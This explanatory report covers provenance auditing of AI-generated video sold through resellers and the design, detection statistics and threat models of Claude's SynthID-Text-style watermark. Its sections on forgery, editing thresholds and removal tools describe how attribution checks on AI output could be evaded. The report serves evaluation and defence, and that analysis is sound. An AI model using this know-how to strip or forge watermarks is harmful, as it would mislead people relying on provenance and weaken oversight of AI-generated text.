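Buyers of AI-generated video have a practical reason to check signatures, because many buy through resellers, and a dishonest reseller could charge for a vendor's premium tier and deliver a cheaper one. In *Visual Attribution Limits and Graded Provenance Auditing in Commercial Video-Generation APIs*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) compared price lists and found that a vendor's cheaper tiers cost 25% to 79% less than its premium ones. In a November 2026 audit, they bought 605 clips from 19 models through one gateway, OpenRouter, and examined what the files could prove.

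They separate four levels of assurance, restated here as questions:

| Question | How a buyer can check | What the audit found |
|---|---|---|
| Is the signature valid and the file unchanged? | Check the signature and the hash | A valid signature can come from a certificate that the signer made for itself. xAI's Grok used a different one for each of 142 clips |
| Is the signer who the buyer thinks it is? | Trace the certificate to an authority the buyer accepts | BytePlus passed, under a policy that accepts an authority outside C2PA's trust list |
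| Does the signed claim match the order? | Compare the model and tier named in the file with those ordered | All 187 clips from three BytePlus tiers matched. Grok signs the same product name for both of its tiers |
| What computation produced the clip? | No signature in the file can show this | Unknown for every model |

A match with the order shows that the vendor's signed statement agrees with what the buyer asked for, not that the statement is true. If the vendor ran the model with fewer processing steps to save money and still signed a statement giving the premium name, the clip would pass every check. Mei and colleagues exclude this case, and theft of the signing key, from the scope of the audit.

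Of the 19 models, 18 attached metadata, but little of it gave buyers evidence they could use. Eight used C2PA and ten used GB 45438, a Chinese labelling standard whose tags identified only the vendor. Buyers couldn't test the integrity of those tags because the vendors hadn't supplied the keys or the method. Only BytePlus's signatures confirmed the tier.

Membership of the C2PA trust list was a poor guide in this sample. BytePlus's certificates trace back to an authority that Mozilla trusts for email, so a tool that used only C2PA's list would presumably report an unknown signer. The certificate on the one Runway clip traced back to an authority on C2PA's list, but the clip's credential failed validation. One clip isn't enough to judge Runway, but the contrast shows that results depend heavily on which signers a buyer accepts.

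Routine processing removed the signed C2PA manifest from all four clips tested, three from BytePlus and one from another vendor's model, FLUX.3. Moving the video into a new container file removed it, and so did compressing the video again.

Mei and colleagues then simulated dishonest resellers by substituting clips in their own collection. When they passed off unprocessed clips from a cheaper BytePlus tier as premium ones, the signature revealed the substitution in all 100 clips at the main resolution. Another 1,020 substitutes, which had been processed or came from a different vendor, all failed verification. Such a failure doesn't prove fraud, but it would justify demanding the vendor's original file if the contract requires the reseller to pass it on unchanged. None of the 187 genuine clips raised a false alarm. The audit didn't observe a real reseller cheating.

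Judging clips by their technical traces or appearance worked much less well. A classifier that chose among six models was right 83.9% of the time on the original files and 45.3% after uniform re-encoding, which also left it fewer features to use. Random guessing would be right 16.7% of the time. For two tiers of the Wan 3.0 model, classifiers that used the picture itself did little better than chance.

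Mei and colleagues calculate what it would take to base an accusation on such a classifier. If a reseller substitutes 10% of clips at random, a batch of 30 contains at least one substitute with probability 1 − 0.9³⁰, or 95.8%. To have a 95% chance of catching this reseller, the buyer has to act on a single suspicious clip. To keep the chance of falsely accusing an honest reseller below 1% per batch, the classifier's false alarm rate q can then be at most about 0.0335% per clip. Showing this with 95% confidence requires the following number of honest clips, without one false alarm:

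N = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − q) ≈ 8,943

That many clips would cost about $1,200 to $10,400 for each model or tier, and the buyer would first need to know that they were honestly labeled. One clip labeled with the wrong tier is enough if it carries a signature from an accepted signer.

Even BytePlus's manifests lacked a trusted timestamp and anything that tied a clip to a particular order. The only time they contained was one the signer had written in, so after a key theft a buyer couldn't tell old clips from backdated ones. Without a link to an order, a reseller could sell the same genuine clip to two customers, and each would see a valid signature and the right tier. A buyer can detect a repeated clip only among their own purchases, by comparing the identifiers in the signed files.

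Mei and colleagues suggest that vendors obtain trusted timestamps and sign a random number that the buyer supplies with each order. A resold clip would contain the wrong number. The buyer would still have to trust the vendor's account of how it made the clip.

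## Checking the claims for a deployed system: Claude's text watermark

Anthropic has explained in some detail how Claude's text watermark works, but has published almost nothing about how reliable it is. Anyone can read about the design it is based on, collect watermarked text and request more from Claude, but most people can't check whether a particular text is watermarked.

### What Anthropic announced and what it has released since

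Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes the method as a version of SynthID-Text. When several words would be equally good, the method chooses between them using a secret key and the few preceding words instead of a random number. The text contains no hidden characters, and the mark doesn't identify the user. Anthropic acknowledges that detection works poorly on short passages and that the mark is sparse in factual text, code and proofread text, where Claude has few free choices. It promised a detection API "soon".

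The table shows what has happened since. Several of the dates come from Desyatirikov, who reread Anthropic's pages while auditing the service.

| Date in 2026 | Status |
|---|---|
| 11 August | Anthropic announces the watermark |
| 14 August | It names SynthID-Text and promises a detection API |
| 1 September | The API enters a private preview for eligible organisations |
| 23 September | Anthropic lists Fable 5.1 as marked, but not the older Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5 |
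| 8 November | It lists both older models as marked |
| 3 December | It lists all 19 models in its table as marked, and detection is still in private preview |

The preview is open to the kinds of organisation that the EU Code entitles to access, and to some companies that have to check their own Claude output. Desyatirikov did not have access. According to Stellman's *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* (2026), most people still had no way to test a text in late November. Anthropic's public page, *Check if a file was made with Claude*, covers only signed metadata in files.

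As of 3 December, Anthropic's help page gave no false positive rate, detection rate or minimum length. Desyatirikov adds that the company doesn't disclose how many preceding words the watermark uses, how many keys there are or when they change, what happens when the same words recur, or when Claude skips the marking.

The help page warns that text from six older models may not reliably carry the mark if a customer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks words. A negative result for text from one of these models is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the settings.

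### How SynthID-Text chooses a word

Google DeepMind's researchers published the design in *Nature* and used it to mark responses in Gemini. As Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, describe it, the scheme goes through three steps for each new token:

1. A hash function combines the secret key with the last four tokens to produce a seed. The same key and the same four tokens always give the same seed, but it looks random to anyone without the key.
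2. The seed gives every token in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1 for each round of a knockout tournament.
3. The model draws candidates from its usual probabilities, with repeats allowed. The candidates meet in pairs, and the one with the higher score for that round goes through. A random choice settles ties.

Suppose the text so far is "The weather today was cold and", and the model is considering four words. With three rounds, the tournament needs 2³ = 8 candidates. The probabilities and scores here are invented:

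| Word | Probability | Score in round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grey | 40% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| overcast | 30% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| windy | 20% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| damp | 10% | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The model happens to draw "grey" three times, "overcast" and "windy" twice each, and "damp" once.

| Round | Matches | Winners |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | grey–overcast, grey–grey, windy–damp, overcast–windy (a tie) | overcast, grey, windy, overcast |
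| 2 | overcast–grey, windy–overcast | grey, windy |
| 3 | grey–windy | grey |

The model writes "grey", which has two points out of a possible three. A word chosen without the key would average 1.5. After four different tokens the scores would be different, and "overcast" might win. When each match has two competitors, each word keeps its original probability, averaged over all seeds. A stronger setting with more competitors makes detection easier but reduces quality somewhat. Anthropic hasn't said which setting it uses, although its description fits the two-competitor version.

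The strength of the mark depends on how much choice the model has. For the first round, the probability that the winning word has a score of 1 is:

Pr(score = 1) = ½ + (1 − C)/4

C is the probability that two independent draws give the same word, which is the sum of the squared word probabilities. If the draws match, the winner's score is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If they differ, the winner has a score of 1 unless both words have 0, so the probability of a 1 rises to ¾. In the example, C is 0.30, so the overall probability of a 1 is 67.5%. If one word has a probability of 99%, as "Mathematica" might after "Newton's *Principia*", the overall probability is about 50.5%, and the word provides almost no evidence of the watermark.

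Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds. Each round reduces the randomness left in the model's word choice, so later rounds add less evidence, and 30 rounds give less than 30 times as much evidence as one.

### What the detector calculates

The detector needs the key and the text, but not the model. It recomputes the seeds, looks up the score of each token in each round and takes the average:

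Score = (1/mT) · Σ g

Here g is a single score of 0 or 1, T is the number of tokens, m is the number of rounds, and the sum covers every token and round. The mean score for text written without the key should be about ½, with a standard deviation of √(1/(4mT)).

For 200 tokens and 30 rounds, the standard deviation is about 0.0065. An average of 0.52 is then 3.1 standard deviations above ½, which chance would produce about once in a thousand texts. With only 50 tokens, the same average is 1.5 standard deviations above, and chance would produce it about 6% of the time. (Neither figure is the probability that Claude wrote the text, which also depends on how common Claude's writing is among the texts checked.)

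As with the green list, repeated phrases can distort this calculation. Blopig's *Claude now watermarks its text*, a post on a research group's blog, gives tables, citation lists and boilerplate methods sections as examples. It asks whether Anthropic counts repeated passages only once, and what false positive rate the company measures on scientific writing. Anthropic hasn't publicly answered either question.

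A detector can also turn scores into a verdict in more than one way. Dathathri and colleagues mostly used a detector trained on marked and unmarked texts, which performed better than a plain average of the scores. They tested it on human-written answers and set its threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of them as watermarked. *TextSeal* (2026), which proposes a rival design, evaluates SynthID-Text with a plain statistical test instead, because the trained detector depends on the texts it learned from. A trained detector's error rates may not hold for a different kind of writing. Anthropic hasn't said which type of detector it uses, or whether its detector can decline to give a verdict on uncertain texts, as the original SynthID-Text design allows.

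### Why there is no single minimum length

The length a detector needs depends on how predictable the text is and how much someone has edited it. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, analyse a simplified case in which an editor without the key replaces each token with probability δ. If the seed uses the h preceding tokens, a token keeps its evidence only if neither it nor any of those h tokens has changed. The share that survives is:

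ρ = (1 − δ)^(h+1)

When the watermark at each token depends on the four preceding tokens, replacing 10% of the text leaves only 59% of the positions that carry evidence intact. The detector can't identify these positions, so it has to average them with the damaged ones. The required length therefore grows with 1/ρ², where ρ is the fraction of positions left intact. An analyst who counts only the surviving tokens will use 1/ρ instead and conclude that the watermark tolerates nearly twice as much editing as it does.

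A standard conservative bound then gives the number of tokens needed:

n = (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))² / (2ε²ρ²)

Here α is the false positive rate, β is the share of marked texts missed, and ε is how far the average score of unedited marked text lies above ½. With a single round and the same freedom of choice as in the weather example, ε is 0.175. To catch 95% of marked texts at a 1% false positive rate, the detector then needs about 245 tokens of unedited text. If 10% of the tokens have been changed, it needs about 375 when the seed uses one preceding token and about 700 when it uses four.

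These numbers don't apply to Claude, because more rounds add evidence and most real text is more predictable than the example. But they show why a provider should publish detection rates for several lengths and types of text, and why the undisclosed context length matters.

The EU Code requires signatories to mark free-form text longer than 200 tokens. In a simulation, Delbianco and colleagues found that texts of about that length may be too short for a firm conclusion after ordinary editing. They propose that detectors report "inconclusive" in such cases. So a provider can follow the Code's marking rule and still produce texts that its own detector can't classify.

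### Claude's watermark at each level of access

A forger tries to make Anthropic's detector attribute text to Claude that Claude didn't produce. Outsiders can't measure whether a forgery succeeds because they don't know the score at which the detector reports a watermark.

Anthropic hasn't claimed in either of its explanations that forgery is infeasible. It calls a positive result "not fully conclusive" because Claude may only have translated or proofread the text, or someone may have changed it afterwards. It doesn't list deliberate forgery as a reason.

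**Public information only.** Anyone can read the 2024 paper and run Google's published code. Anthropic has not disclosed its settings, but under Kerckhoffs's principle an analyst should assume the attacker knows them. An attacker with neither the key nor any marked text can only write text unrelated to the key, which is flagged as watermarked no more often than other unmarked text. This follows from the design if the hash function is sound, but there is no published test of it on Claude.

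**Signed samples.** Outsiders can collect marked text that Claude's users publish. The evidence on what forgers can learn from samples of SynthID-Text is mixed. In tests by Carmona and colleagues, the detector accepted forgeries hardly more often than ordinary unmarked text, whereas *DITTO* (2025) reports highly effective forgery in laboratory tests. Neither study tested Claude's watermark. Dathathri and colleagues, who developed SynthID-Text, list stealing, forgery and removal among the weaknesses of watermarks like theirs. A reviewer therefore has no basis for calling Claude's watermark either forgeable or safe against attackers who have only signed samples.

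The evidence is clearer for someone who edits a genuine sample. Anthropic expects light editing to leave some of the watermark in place. If the seed uses the four preceding tokens, replacing one token affects at most five positions, or 2.5% of a 200-token text. A positive result therefore can't show that Claude wrote any particular sentence.

**Metered generation access.** Subscribers and API customers can request marked text from Anthropic, and customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft can do so through those companies' cloud services. These users have more control over the content than it might seem, because they can ask Claude to translate text they supply. Anthropic confirms that a translation by Claude carries the watermark because Claude chooses every word, even though the user supplied the meaning. The mark is genuine, so it isn't a forgery, but a reader could easily take it as proof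 that the ideas came from Claude.

Customers may also have unmarked text from the same model for comparison. Desyatirikov compared output from Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5 before and after their watermark status changed, but noted that Anthropic hadn't said whether anything else about the service changed at the same time. No one has published a forgery test on Claude's output at this level of access.

**Unlimited generation access.** What matters is how many samples an attacker can collect that were marked with the same key. Anthropic hasn't disclosed its key schedule, so outsiders can't calculate that number from a limit on requests. Anthropic makes no claim about attackers with large budgets, and there is no published evidence on how Claude's watermark holds up against them. The forgery rates reported earlier for 10,000 samples are for a different watermark.

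**Source code and model weights.** Google's SynthID-Text code is public, but Anthropic's version of it and Claude's weights are not. SynthID-Text keeps its key outside the model, so someone with leaked weights could generate unmarked text but wouldn't learn the key. Anthropic makes no claim about attackers with this level of access, and nobody has published a test of whether they could forge Claude's watermark.

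**Private key or use of the signer.** Like the green-list watermark, the published design uses the same key for marking and detection, which is a good reason to offer detection through an API. The systems that serve Claude on partner clouds also need the key, or access to a system that uses it. Anthropic hasn't described how it protects the key or what it would do after a leak. A reviewer should ask about both, but the lack of a public description isn't evidence of a weakness.

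Ordinary users have no access to the detector. Approved organisations have some, but Anthropic hasn't published how many queries they may make or whether the detector returns a verdict or a score. Carmona and colleagues gave their forgers no detector, so their low forgery rates don't apply to an attacker with a stolen preview account. Anthropic plans to widen access, and each expansion will make older analyses less relevant.

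Blopig predicts that universities could use the detector to catch long, unedited Claude essays with "essentially zero false accusations". This seems too optimistic because the false positive rate is unpublished, and the prediction doesn't account for someone deliberately putting the watermark on another person's work.

### Removal tools that nobody could test

Within days of the August announcement, developers were advertising tools to remove Claude's watermark. SC Media's *Market for AI watermark removal tools emerges after Anthropic's Claude update* (2026) reported on 13 August that one project had more than 4,500 stars on GitHub. Stanciuc's *Anthropic's AI watermark already has removal tools* (2026) reported that the project had passed 14,000 stars six days later.

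The stars showed that people were interested in the tools, but there was no evidence that the tools worked. Anthropic hadn't released a detector, so neither the developers nor their users could check. SC Media noted that many of the tools strip metadata or hidden characters, which has no effect on a watermark made of word choices. The developer of the most popular tool admitted that the part meant to rewrite text didn't work yet. The Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026) reports in *人工智慧浮水印攻防戰 繞過工具迅速湧現挑戰AI辨識* that the developer built it in about five hours and didn't guarantee complete removal.

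None of this shows that the watermark is hard to remove. Anthropic says a complete rewrite removes it, and Gloaguen, who developed the test for traces of forgery, told reporters the same. Outsiders also could not check Anthropic's statement that light editing probably leaves some of the watermark.

A fair test needs the provider's detector, texts known to carry the mark, and a result for each text before and after the tool has changed it. Suppose the detector recognizes 60 of 100 short marked texts before treatment and 55 afterwards. Looking only at the second number would suggest that the tool removed 45 marks, when the net loss was 5. The test should also report the false positive rate and whether the text kept its meaning, since removing a mark is of little use if the text becomes nonsense.

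Organisations in the preview have been able to run such tests since September. They could publish detection rates for each text length and amount of editing without publishing a removal method. A passing score from a general AI-text detector can't replace these tests, because such detectors look for typical AI phrasing and don't have Anthropic's key.

### Faults to look for in a security claim

The same faults can appear in a claim by a provider, a researcher or someone selling a removal tool.

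| Fault | What to ask | How it could mislead someone about Claude |
|---|---|---|
| The claim doesn't name the attacker's access | What could the attacker collect, request and check? | "Secure" might refer to a stranger who has read the 2024 paper, or to a customer with thousands of marked responses |
| It rests on one fixed number of samples | How does the result change with more samples, and how long does each key last? | A test with 200 texts doesn't cover a customer who can collect 200 a day |
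| It offers robustness as proof of unforgeability | Did anyone test whether false texts pass? | A mark that survives light editing can also survive an edit that reverses the meaning |
| The attacker can't query the detector | Who has access now, how many queries do they get, and what does each answer reveal? | A result that assumes no detector doesn't cover a preview account |
| The attacker doesn't know the design | Does the result hold if every setting except the key is public? | The undisclosed context length may slow an attacker down, but nobody can measure by how much |
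| The results come from another version | Do the model, settings, keys, detector and date match the deployed system? | Tests of Google's released code don't show how Anthropic's version performs |
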